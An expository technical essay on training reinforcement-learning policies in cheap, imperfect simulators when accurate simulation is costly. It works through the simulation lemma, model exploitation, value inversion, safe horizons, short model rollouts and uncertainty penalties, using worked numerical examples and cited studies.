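# Training policies in cheap simulators when accurate simulation is expensive

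## Why train in a simulator that is known to be wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Sifaou and Simeone (2025) write in *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* that this typically takes millions of interactions with a high-fidelity simulator. An accurate simulation of air flowing over a wing, for example, can be far too slow to provide that many.

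Researchers therefore often train the agent in a substitute that takes less compute, such as a simplified physical model or a neural network that imitates the accurate simulation. They know that the substitute is wrong in places. They run the accurate simulator only occasionally, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how to use those few runs. Research on this problem goes by several names: multi-fidelity reinforcement learning, surrogate modelling, model-based reinforcement learning and, when the physical world takes the place of the accurate simulator, sim-to-real transfer.

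### The reinforcement-learning loop

The standard formal description is the Markov decision process (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). At each time step t, the agent observes the environment's state s_t and takes an action a_t. For a wind farm, the state might be the wind speed and the direction each turbine faces, and an action might turn one turbine by a few degrees. The environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1} with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) and returns a reward r(s_t, a_t), here the power produced. The transition probabilities P depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

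The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a | s), usually a neural network whose weights change during training. One run of a policy is a rollout, and a run with a definite end is an episode. The sum of rewards over a run is the return. Tasks with no natural end could have an infinite return, so, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Chance affects most runs, and the same policy earns different returns on different days. Its value is the average, or expected, return:

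$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. An agent that earned 1 at every step would have a return of 1/(1−γ) = 100. This number is called the effective horizon, and it roughly measures how many future steps matter.

Training is a search for the policy with the largest J. Policy gradient methods, a widely used family of algorithms, run the current policy, use the rewards to estimate which small change to the network's weights would raise J, make that change and start again. Each estimate is an average over noisy rollouts, and the cycle may repeat thousands of times, which is why training takes millions of steps. With too little data, training can fail. In *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026)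 trained a simulated humanoid to walk over rough terrain with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient algorithm. When they cut the accurate data far below the usual amount, the humanoid never got off its knees.

### A cheap simulator and an expensive one

Let P and r be the transition dynamics and reward function of the expensive simulator, and P̂ and r̂ those of the cheap one. The two simulators have the same states and actions, but their dynamics and rewards may differ. A policy π therefore has value J(π) in the expensive simulator and Ĵ(π) in the cheap one. Training in the cheap simulator maximises Ĵ, but the goal is a policy with high J.

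This can work even when P̂ and r̂ are badly off, because a policy needs only the right choice of action. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and let Q̂\* be the same quantity in the cheap simulator. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, give the condition under which the best policy in simulation is also the best policy in reality, assuming that each has a unique optimal policy:

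$$\arg\max_a \hat{Q}^*(s,a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

A simulator that doubled every reward but was otherwise accurate would double every return, yet its optimal policy would still be correct. Errors do harm when they change which action is best, and training tends to produce policies that exploit such errors, a problem called model exploitation.

An expert can make a cheap simulator by leaving out part of the physics. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes the standard hierarchy of models for turbulent flow: direct numerical simulation resolves the turbulence at every scale, large eddy simulation leaves out the small scales, and Reynolds-averaged models work with averages over time. Simplifying the geometry is another option. *Physics-guided surrogate learning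 enables zero-shot control of turbulent wings* (2026) trained controllers in a turbulent channel, where the flow is much simpler than over a wing, and then applied them to a wing without retraining. The estimated efficiency gain was 10,500-fold per controller, though part of that came from collecting experience in parallel rather than from the simpler simulation.

A world model is a simulator that is learned from data and takes little compute to run. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its most standard form as a model that predicts the next state, or a sequence of states, from the current state and an action. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes agents trained with world models to control convection in a heated fluid. Rollouts in the learned models ran 25.6 times faster on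 average than direct numerical simulation. The agents clearly beat both baselines, but none matched an agent that had trained on the full simulation for 400,000 interactions.

Sometimes the reward itself needs a substitute. *Policy-DRIFT* (2026), on controlling turbulent flow, used a separate reward predictor that took about ten hours to train on one GPU. Learned rewards like this matter most when a single evaluation requires a long computation or an experiment.

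In practice, errors in P̂ are hard to separate from errors in r̂. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models*, Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026) trained a neural network to imitate a call-centre simulation, predicting waiting times and other measures for each half-hour. A fixed formula turns those predictions into a reward, with one penalty when the wait exceeds 2 and another when it exceeds 4. The network's typical error on waiting times was about 1. If the error and the thresholds are in the same units, a seemingly modest error in the dynamics will often cause the formula to apply a penalty wrongly or miss one.

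### An illustrative budget

As an illustration, suppose that training takes 10 million steps, and that each step takes 1 millisecond in the cheap simulator and 10 seconds in the expensive one. Training would then take 2.8 hours in the cheap simulator and about 3.2 years in the expensive one. In one day, the expensive simulator could run 8,640 steps, which is 86 episodes of 100 steps each and less than 0.1% of the training run.

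Running many copies of the expensive simulator at once can shorten training, but it doesn't reduce the computing bill. A thousand copies would finish in a little over a day, if the algorithm could use that much parallel experience. When the accurate system is a physical rig, there may be only one.

The gap in real projects is often smaller. For the flow around a rotating cylinder, *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) reports 32,768 steps of the accurate solver for one PPO training run without a surrogate. Training with a learned surrogate used 4,600 steps: 3,000 recorded in advance, then eight batches of 200 collected with the policy as it trained. That is about a seventh as many and would fit inside the illustrative day. Developing the method's gradient estimates took another 1,500 solver steps, and counting all of them toward a single run would lower the reduction to a little over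 five-fold.

Counting the time needed to generate a surrogate's training data can change whether the surrogate saves time overall. In the call-centre study, training on the original simulation took about 80 replications, or 116 seconds. Training first on the surrogate took 10 seconds, after which fewer than 5 replications of the original were enough. Ghasemloo and colleagues report this as roughly a four-fold saving, including the surrogate's training time. But the surrogate learned from 200 replications of the original simulation, and that figure does not appear to include the time to run them. At the same speed they would take about 290 seconds, longer than training the agent directly. The surrogate does save time if those runs already exist, for example because an earlier agent produced them and the manager now wants a different reward. In that case the study found about a two-fold saving,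 90 seconds instead of 208.

### What 86 episodes can do

The most direct use of the expensive episodes is to test the policy. Freezing the policy, running it in (P, r) and averaging the returns gives an estimate of J(π). With 86 independent episodes, the standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the returns divided by √86, or about 11% of the standard deviation. This is precise enough to detect a policy that has failed outright, but may not be precise enough to tell two good policies apart.

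*Noise Steering* (2026) ran a test of this kind. It used FLORIS, a steady-state model of the wakes behind wind turbines, to train a policy that steers the turbines under a noise limit. It then ran the policy in FAST.Farm, a slower simulator in which the wakes develop over time. Once the wakes had settled, the policy chose turbine angles close to those it had chosen in FLORIS. This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin, because the detailed comparison covers one episode at one steady wind speed, after a calibration had already narrowed the gap between the two simulators. The wakes also took about 75 steps to settle, so most of a 100-step episode would fall in a phase that FLORIS does not represent.

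The expensive episodes can instead be used to compute the training updates, with cheap episodes reducing the noise in those updates. Liu and colleagues do this with a control variate, a cheap quantity that rises and falls with the expensive one and whose average is easy to estimate from many cheap runs. On a physical robot arm, their method learned stably from 4 real episodes per update, so 86 episodes would be enough for 21 updates.

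Alternatively, the episodes can be used to change the cheap simulator, usually by refitting P̂ to the new data so that it predicts better. Anand and colleagues instead propose a bilevel method. An inner loop trains a policy in (P̂, r̂), and an outer loop adjusts P̂ and r̂ to improve that policy's return in the real environment, whether or not the predictions become more accurate. They have tried it only on simple simulated examples.

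In engineering work outside reinforcement learning, Peherstorfer and colleagues sort the ways of managing several models into three groups, which correspond fairly closely to testing, correcting and changing. Filtering runs the accurate model only where a result from the faster model shows it is needed, fusion combines the outputs of both, and adaptation improves the faster model as results from the accurate one come in.

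A project can combine all of these uses, but once an expensive run has helped to train the policy or adjust the simulator, it is no longer an independent test of the result. Someone who uses all 86 episodes for training may get a better policy, but will have no independent estimate of how good it is.

### Expensive does not mean true

A simulator is expensive only relative to a cheaper one. Peherstorfer and colleagues define a high-fidelity model as one with the accuracy that the task requires, so a Reynolds-averaged flow model can be the expensive reference in one study and the cheap substitute in the next. There may also be more than two simulators, ranging from cheap to expensive. Sifaou and Simeone study that case under a fixed budget, and in each round they pick the simulator that should yield the most information about which candidate policy is best per unit of cost.

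FAST.Farm, the reference in the wind-farm test, shows how far the reference itself may stand from reality. According to *WFCRL* (2025), a benchmark for wind-farm control, it has a record of extensive validation against real wind-farm data and more detailed simulations. Yet the benchmark's developers knew of no study that explicitly checked whether turbine angles optimised in FAST.Farm carry over to a real wind farm. Predicting measurements well and ranking policies correctly are different achievements. If J_real(π) is a policy's value in the world, then

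$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi) = \big[J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big] + \big[J(\pi) - \hat{J}(\pi)\big]$$

and runs of the expensive simulator measure only the right-hand bracket. When the expensive side is the physical system itself, as with the robot arm, the other bracket is zero.

### Solving a simulator, or using it as a stand-in

How much freedom an algorithm should have inside a simulator depends on what the simulator is for. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) argue in *Position* that reinforcement-learning researchers regularly confuse two purposes. One is solving the simulator, as when an engineer looks for the best controller for a simulation of a planned wastewater plant in order to assess the design. The other is using the simulator as a stand-in for deployment, as when a researcher uses a game to find out how an algorithm would learn while controlling a real system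 that nobody can pause or rewind.

Interactions with a simulator have no real consequences, so one can run parallel copies, reset to a chosen state, and sample several outcomes of the same action, all of which are impossible in deployment. Someone whose goal is to solve the simulator should use all three, and should report the best policy found and the total computation. Someone using the simulator as a stand-in for deployment should run one copy, without resetting to chosen states, and should count the rewards earned during learning. The same algorithm can be judged differently depending on the goal. In one experiment, PPO reached a good policy and then deteriorated as training continued. That is a fine result for solving a simulator, since one can save the good policy and stop, but a bad one for an agent that has to keep learning in deployment.

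Vandergrift and colleagues use Dreamer, an agent that learned a world model of Minecraft, to answer the objection that a simulator's purpose is always clear from context. Learning a model suggests that Minecraft is a stand-in, because an agent that only had to solve the game could plan with the game itself. But Dreamer trained on 64 copies of the game at once, which no deployed agent could do. I find this a persuasive example of confusion about purpose, though it doesn't show how common the confusion is.

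Training in a cheap simulator doesn't fit neatly into this distinction. Vandergrift and colleagues treat sim-to-real work as a separate case that includes solving a simulator as one step, and the same description fits here. The agent is solving a simulator when it trains in (P̂, r̂), so parallel copies, resets and discarded failures are all allowed. They are still harmless in the expensive simulator, but they cost money, and every hyperparameter setting tried there uses some of the 86 episodes. On a physical system, the restrictions of deployment apply in full. The robot-arm method of Liu and colleagues respects them, since the robot just carries out its episodes and only the simulation has to restart from the states the robot passed through.

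## Why do policies find the simulator's errors?

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a game from VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent moves left or right to dodge them. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

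Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by a random policy. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The second network produces a probability distribution over what might come next, and a setting called the temperature controls how random each draw from it is. A new policy with only 1,088 weights then trained entirely on the second network's predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber repeated the training at five temperatures and tested each trained policy on 100 games of the real VizDoom.

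| Temperature | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy averaged 210 ± 108 in the real game, so at the lowest temperature the controller did no better than random there, even though it was nearly perfect in the simulated game.

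Two different faults explain these numbers. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the imitation never fired, whatever the agent did. Any policy would have scored close to the maximum, so the agent had nothing to learn. In some early experiments, however, the agent found movements that kept the monsters from firing, or that made a fireball vanish as it formed. Only this second fault is model exploitation, because the optimiser found the error by searching. The controller could also read the second network's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

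Raising the temperature makes the imitation less predictable, so a trick that depends on a precise quirk of the network stops working reliably. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820. But comparing the five temperatures took 500 real games, far more than the 86 expensive episodes in the illustrative budget.

### A search selects for flattering errors

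The simulator's estimate of a policy's value is Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π), where J(π) is the true value and e(π) is the simulator's error. Training searches for policies with a high Ĵ, which can result from a high J or a high e.

Suppose that 1,000 policies all have a true value of 50, and that the simulator's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The highest estimate will be about 66 on average, which is 16 points too high, even though the estimates are unbiased for a policy picked at random. With only 10 policies the excess would be about 8, so searching more policies makes the overestimate worse.

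The search may still be worthwhile. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 5, the winner will score about 73 in the cheap simulator and have a true value of about 61. The average is 50, so about half of the winner's apparent lead is real. Training in the cheap simulator works badly when the errors vary much more than the true values, because a long search then selects almost entirely for error.

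Gradient-based training never draws up a list of candidates, but the same selection happens one step at a time. Let ∇J be the gradient of J, the vector of rates at which J changes as each of the policy's weights changes. A small training step follows ∇Ĵ = ∇J + ∇e, and it changes the true value and the error at these rates:

$$\text{true value: } \|\nabla J\|^2 + \nabla J\cdot\nabla e \qquad\qquad \text{error: } \|\nabla e\|^2 + \nabla J\cdot\nabla e$$

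Early in training, the gradient of the true return, ∇J, is usually large, so J rises. Near the best policy, ∇J shrinks towards zero, but the gradient of the simulator's error, ∇e, generally doesn't, so the steps increasingly follow the error. Even an agent that started with the truly best policy would move away from it.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe this pattern in earlier experiments with proxy rewards, where the true return first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The gradient argument doesn't explain why the collapse was sudden. Better optimisation can also uncover behaviour that a weaker search missed. They cite work in which a simulated cheetah learned to cartwheel, and outperformed earlier gaits by so much that it broke the physics simulator.

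When the cheap simulator is a world model, its errors also tend to be largest where it had little data. According to *RENEW* (2026), when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, the model is unreliable outside the data, and a policy that plans in the model will find the unreliable transitions. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on data from one policy, then tested it on each new version of the policy as the policy changed. The model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it grew more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

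Training moves a policy towards bad actions that the simulator makes look good and away from good actions that it makes look bad. The second kind of error goes unnoticed because the policy avoids the action, so the two kinds don't cancel out. In the real environment, an agent that overrates an action will try it, earn less than expected and lower its estimate. A fixed simulator gives the same false reward every time, so trying the action doesn't correct the estimate.

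### How small errors compound

An error in the dynamics also affects everything after it. If a simulated car drifts ten centimetres too far left, every later step starts from the wrong place. Janner and colleagues recorded 450 steps of a simulated robot hopping, then replayed the same actions 1,000 times in a learned model. The predictions gradually spread apart and lost the regular hopping motion.

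To put a number on this, let δ be the total variation distance between the two simulators, at whichever state and action they differ most:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

If δ = 0.01, one can match the random draws of the two simulators so that they produce the same next state at least 99% of the time. The chance that two matched runs are still identical after t steps is at least (1−δ)^t. This chance may be as low as 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500.

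The simulation lemma turns this into a limit on the error in a policy's value. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε_R be the largest error in the cheap simulator's rewards. In the notation used here, the original lemma states:

$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The error in a policy's estimated value can grow in proportion to the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) when the simulator's rewards are wrong, and with the square of the horizon when its dynamics are wrong. A wrong reward adds error only at the step where it occurs, whereas a wrong transition can also add error at every later step.

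For long horizons, the simulation lemma's bound is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, no policy's return can exceed 100, but at δ = 0.05 the lemma's bound on the error is 495. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, attribute this to double counting. At every step, the usual proof adds another δ to the probability mass on which the two simulators differ, even after they already differ on all of it.

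Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two distributions over states instead. At least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1−δ)^t remains after t steps. Inside the overlap, the two simulators' rewards differ by at most ε_R. Outside it they differ by at most 1, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives:

$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

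With accurate rewards and γ = 0.99, the limit at δ = 0.05 falls from 495 to 83. At δ = 0.01 it falls from 99 to 50. At δ = 0.001 it falls only from 9.9 to 9.0, because the old limit was already nearly right for small errors.

Lobel and Parr prove that no tighter limit is possible under the same assumptions by constructing a pair of simulators that reaches this one. In the first, the agent stays in a state and receives a reward of 1 at every step. In the second, the agent leaves that state with probability δ at each step and receives no reward afterwards, which has the same effect as extra discounting.

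These limits apply to one policy run in two simulators. Someone who trains in the cheap simulator also wants to know how much worse the resulting policy π̂ is than the truly best policy π\*. The loss splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the cheap simulator. The loss is therefore at most twice the limit above. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this bound is 18 points out of a possible 100. With δ = 0.01, it is 99.5, which excludes almost no possible loss. The last bracket is the amount by which the cheap simulator overestimates π̂, and the search for the best policy inflates it.

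### When two simulators rank policies in opposite orders

For choosing a policy, only the order in which a simulator ranks the candidates matters. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by value inversion. The cheap simulator is exploitable relative to the expensive one if there are two policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

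with the same reward function on both sides. The definition copies an earlier one from Skalse and colleagues, who held the dynamics fixed and compared two reward functions. They call such a pair of rewards hackable.

By the main theorem, value inversions occur on any policy set that contains an open subset, unless the simulators rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. A set contains an open subset if it includes at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently similar. The VizDoom imitation at temperature 0.10 comes close to assigning every policy the same value.

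The proof compares the gradients of J and Ĵ. In a finite environment, a policy's value is the solution of a set of linear equations, which makes it a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. The value is therefore a smooth function of the policy and has a gradient at each point. At any policy inside the open subset, unless ∇J and ∇Ĵ point in exactly the same direction, some change to the policy raises J and lowers Ĵ. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the simulators rank in opposite orders.

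This leaves the possibility that the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open subset. The behaviour of a ratio of polynomials on a small region determines its behaviour everywhere, so the gradients would then point in the same direction across the whole space of policies, and the two simulators would have to rank every pair of policies identically.

The existence of an inversion does not show that training will do harm. If the gradients have equal length and are 26 degrees apart, an inversion exists nearby, but a small step along ∇Ĵ still improves J at 90% of the best possible rate. Such a step lowers J only if the angle exceeds 90 degrees. The theorem proves that the two simulators disagree in some directions, but a training run may never take one of them.

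The theorem doesn't strictly cover most neural-network policies either. A network usually has far fewer weights than there are combinations of states and actions, so the policies it can represent contain no open subset of the full space. Half of the proof still holds. If the gradients with respect to the network's weights point in different directions at any setting of those weights, there is an inversion nearby. But it no longer follows that agreement in one region implies agreement everywhere.

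Inversions exist even among good policies, because the set of policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best contains an open subset. They also exist among nearly deterministic policies, for the same reason.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that exploitation implies hacking. If wrong dynamics reverse the order of π and π′, we can keep the true dynamics and define a new reward equal to the occupancy of π′ minus the occupancy of π. This rewards whatever π′ does more often than π, so π′ scores higher. The wrong reward therefore produces the same reversal without any error in the dynamics. The construction requires already knowing such a pair of policies, so it doesn't help find exploits.

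The converse is false, because some errors in the reward have no counterpart among errors in the dynamics. Suppose the true reward is given for pressing a left button and the proxy reward for pressing a right one, regardless of the state. The two rewards rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. No error in the dynamics could reverse either ranking, because the agent's reward doesn't depend on which state it reaches. Even a perfect dynamics model would therefore not protect against this kind of reward error.

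When the set of policies is finite, some proxies never reverse a true preference, while others do. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, which makes eight policies. If every room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses a true preference, though it treats some unequal outcomes as equal. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic does reverse one, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

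A safe proxy of the harmless kind provably exists for every finite policy set, provided the policies' occupancies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition, which the original proof had overlooked. Such a proxy can be found by gradually rotating the true reward towards its opposite. Any preference between policies must pass through a tie before it reverses, so stopping at the first tie gives the proxy.

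There is no such guarantee for dynamics, as a task with two states and three policies shows. One policy earns the maximum at every step, one earns nothing, and the third always falls in between, whatever the dynamics are. Every possible simulator ranks the three in the same order, so no safe simulator exists that ranks them differently. This disproves a general existence theorem, even though a wrong simulator can do no harm in this task.

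The simulation lemma is more useful for a shortlist of policies, where it can guarantee the correct ranking. If the true values of any two policies on the list are at least 10 apart, and the cheap simulator's error for each policy is below 5, the simulator ranks them all correctly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a similarly limited guarantee for rewards. Its repaired reward is unhackable on a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the policy optimal under the repaired reward. No margin can separate all the policies in a training run, because training moves through a continuum of them.

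### The safe horizon

Small inversions may not matter in practice, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε. A simulator is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies exists for which each simulator prefers a different policy by more than ε. For this to happen, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. If the tight simulation lemma limits every error to ε or less, no such pair can exist. Solving for the effective horizon at which the limit equals ε gives the safe horizon:

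$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

If the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most H, the simulator is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies. When ε = 1, the formula for H simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. The guarantee then holds for effective horizons up to 11 when δ = 0.01 and up to 101 when δ = 0.0001, so the error has to shrink by a factor of 100 for the horizon to grow about tenfold.

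The required accuracy rises this steeply with the horizon partly because ε is held fixed. The maximum return equals the effective horizon, so a tolerance of 1 is 9% of the maximum at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the tolerance is instead always 10% of the maximum return, the same bound gives a safe horizon of about 1 + 0.11/δ. That is 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 at δ = 0.0001, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy makes the safe horizon almost a hundred times longer. Which tolerance applies depends on whether the user cares about absolute or relative losses.

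The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, and it assumes that the cheap simulator's reward is correct. Its bound depends on the worst error at any state and action, including states that no sensible policy visits. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares this bound with the largest actual inversion in three-state examples with γ = 0.9. In one pair of simulators, the bound is 8.8 and the largest inversion is 0.66; in another, they are 8.5 and 4.35.

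Total variation distance is also a poor measure for most engineering simulators. If both simulators are deterministic and their predicted next states always differ, even if only in the sixth decimal place, then δ = 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε, little more than a single step. A fluid simulation with tiny rounding errors would get the same δ as one whose predictions were completely wrong.

The theorem also doesn't predict what any particular optimiser will do. Skalse and colleagues make the same reservation about their own result, stressing that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The safe horizon is best used as a guide to how quickly guarantees run out. Setting γ directly from it would be a mistake, because a policy trained with an effective horizon of 11 steps largely ignores consequences 50 steps away. The approximate simulator might then rank policies correctly for the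 wrong objective.

### Short rollouts

If errors compound with the length of a rollout, an obvious remedy is to keep rollouts short. Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), developed by Janner and colleagues, does this without shortening the task. It collects data in the real environment and trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state and reward. It then replaces a few long simulated episodes with many short rollouts, each running the current policy in the model for k steps from a state the agent visited in the real environment, and trains the policy on the results.

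How long should the branches be? Janner and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between the policy's real return and its return under this branching scheme. Let ε_π be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities since the data came in, and ε_m the model's average error under the new policy, both as total variation distances. With rewards of at most r_max, the gap is no greater than

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

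Longer branches shrink the terms with ε_π, because the current policy controls more of the trajectory, but they add model error. Going from k to k + 1 steps tightens the limit as long as γ^k ε_π > ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.05 and ε_m = 0.04, the best length is 23 steps. If the model's error is as large as the change in the policy, the best length is zero.

Janner and colleagues first derived a more pessimistic version of the bound, in which the model's error under the new policy could be as large as the original error plus twice the change in the policy. Under that version, the best number of model steps is always zero. They justified using the model only after measuring how well it generalised to nearby policies, so the case for MBPO is more empirical than theoretical.

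On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO took 300,000 real steps to match what soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong model-free method, achieved in 3 million. On the hopping task, the best schedule lengthened the branches from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step branches kept much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps trained a worse policy even though the model was still fairly accurate at that range, and branches of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Returns in the hopping model closely tracked real returns. Across the tasks, the models tended to underestimate real returns, whereas a policy exploiting model errors would have produced overestimates.

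MBPO cannot train without the accurate simulator. Every branch starts from a real state, so it explores only near states the agent has already reached, and consequences beyond k steps have to come from a learned estimate of future returns. At 10 seconds each, 300,000 real steps would take about 35 days. MBPO also shifts computation into policy training. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that MBPO needs 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that simulated transitions in practice often outnumber real ones by a factor of 5 to 20, but still describes the real ones as essential for limiting model bias.

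A fixed k is crude because the same model may be accurate for 50 steps from one state and only 2 from another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to set the length of each branch based on where the model is estimated to be reliable. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar rule earlier, while training the world model. It stops a rollout when uncertainty about the model's predictions gets too high, so rollouts lengthen as the model improves.

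Recent work has also weakened the case for very short rollouts. Errors compound each time the simulator takes its own prediction as the next input, so predicting many steps at once gives them fewer chances to compound. Ding describes a diffusion world model that does this and whose performance held up at a horizon of 31 steps. *MAC-v2* (2026) learns from video frames and treats a block of several actions as one unit. If a block contained five actions, 100 time steps would take 20 predictions instead of 100. The paper attributes much of the method's performance to long rollouts, whereas several earlier methods that learn from images stopped at 5 steps. These methods don't remove the underlying problem, and the survey *World Models* (2026) still lists model exploitation as a central concern.

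### Penalties on model uncertainty

MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, let the policy train at length in the model but make unreliable regions unattractive. Both are for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and can collect nothing more. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u(s, a) estimates how uncertain the model is about the outcome of action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The estimate usually comes from an ensemble of networks trained on the same data, whose predictions tend to agree where data was plentiful and diverge where it was scarce. A more drastic method, MOReL, sends the agent to an absorbing state, which it can never leave, whenever a transition is too uncertain, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* explains. That state has a low reward, so the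 policy learns to avoid it.

Both assume that an underestimate is safer than an overestimate. Suppose the penalties are large enough that every policy's penalised value is at or below its true value. Then the true value of the policy with the highest penalised value is at least that high. The search can no longer select a policy that looks good in the simulator but fails in reality, because no policy's value is overestimated.

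The penalty makes training cautious, so it rules out even an excellent policy if that policy passes through states that the data barely covers. The temperature in the VizDoom experiment had a similar drawback, since it added randomness everywhere, including where the network was accurate. At the highest setting, the real score fell from 1,092 to 753, although it varied much less from game to game.

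The guarantee also depends on u. An ensemble can detect a lack of data, but its members may all give the same wrong answer. The problem is worse for a simulator that an expert simplified by leaving out some of the physics. A steady-state wake model such as FLORIS has no ensemble, and it returns the same answer, with no indication of uncertainty, during the 75 steps in which the real wakes are still forming. Finding out where a penalty belongs would require some runs of the accurate simulator. *RENEW* instead repairs the world model with information about which behaviour is preferable. Minimax methods adjust the simulator by looking for the errors that would do the most damage.

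### Limits on how far occupancy may drift

The remaining remedy restricts the policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that people design a proxy reward with some ordinary behaviour in mind. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. Laidlaw and colleagues call this behaviour the base policy, and require only that the proxy and true reward correlate over the states and actions it visits. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true return than the base policy. This definition is narrower than Skalse and colleagues', under which almost every proxy is hackable.

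To prevent it, they subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy's occupancy moves away from the base policy's. Let μ and μ_b be the two occupancies, scaled to sum to 1. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence between them is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\mu_b(s,a)\left(\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_b(s,a)}-1\right)^2$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why this is a natural choice. If σ is the standard deviation of the proxy's error over the base policy's occupancy, then moving to the new policy can change the average error per step by at most σ√χ². With σ = 0.1 and χ² = 4, the proxy can overrate the new policy by at most 0.2 per step relative to the base policy. The bound uses the proxy's typical error where the base policy goes, which is much easier to estimate than its worst error anywhere. If the new policy goes somewhere the base policy never does, χ² becomes infinite and the bound no longer limits the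 error.

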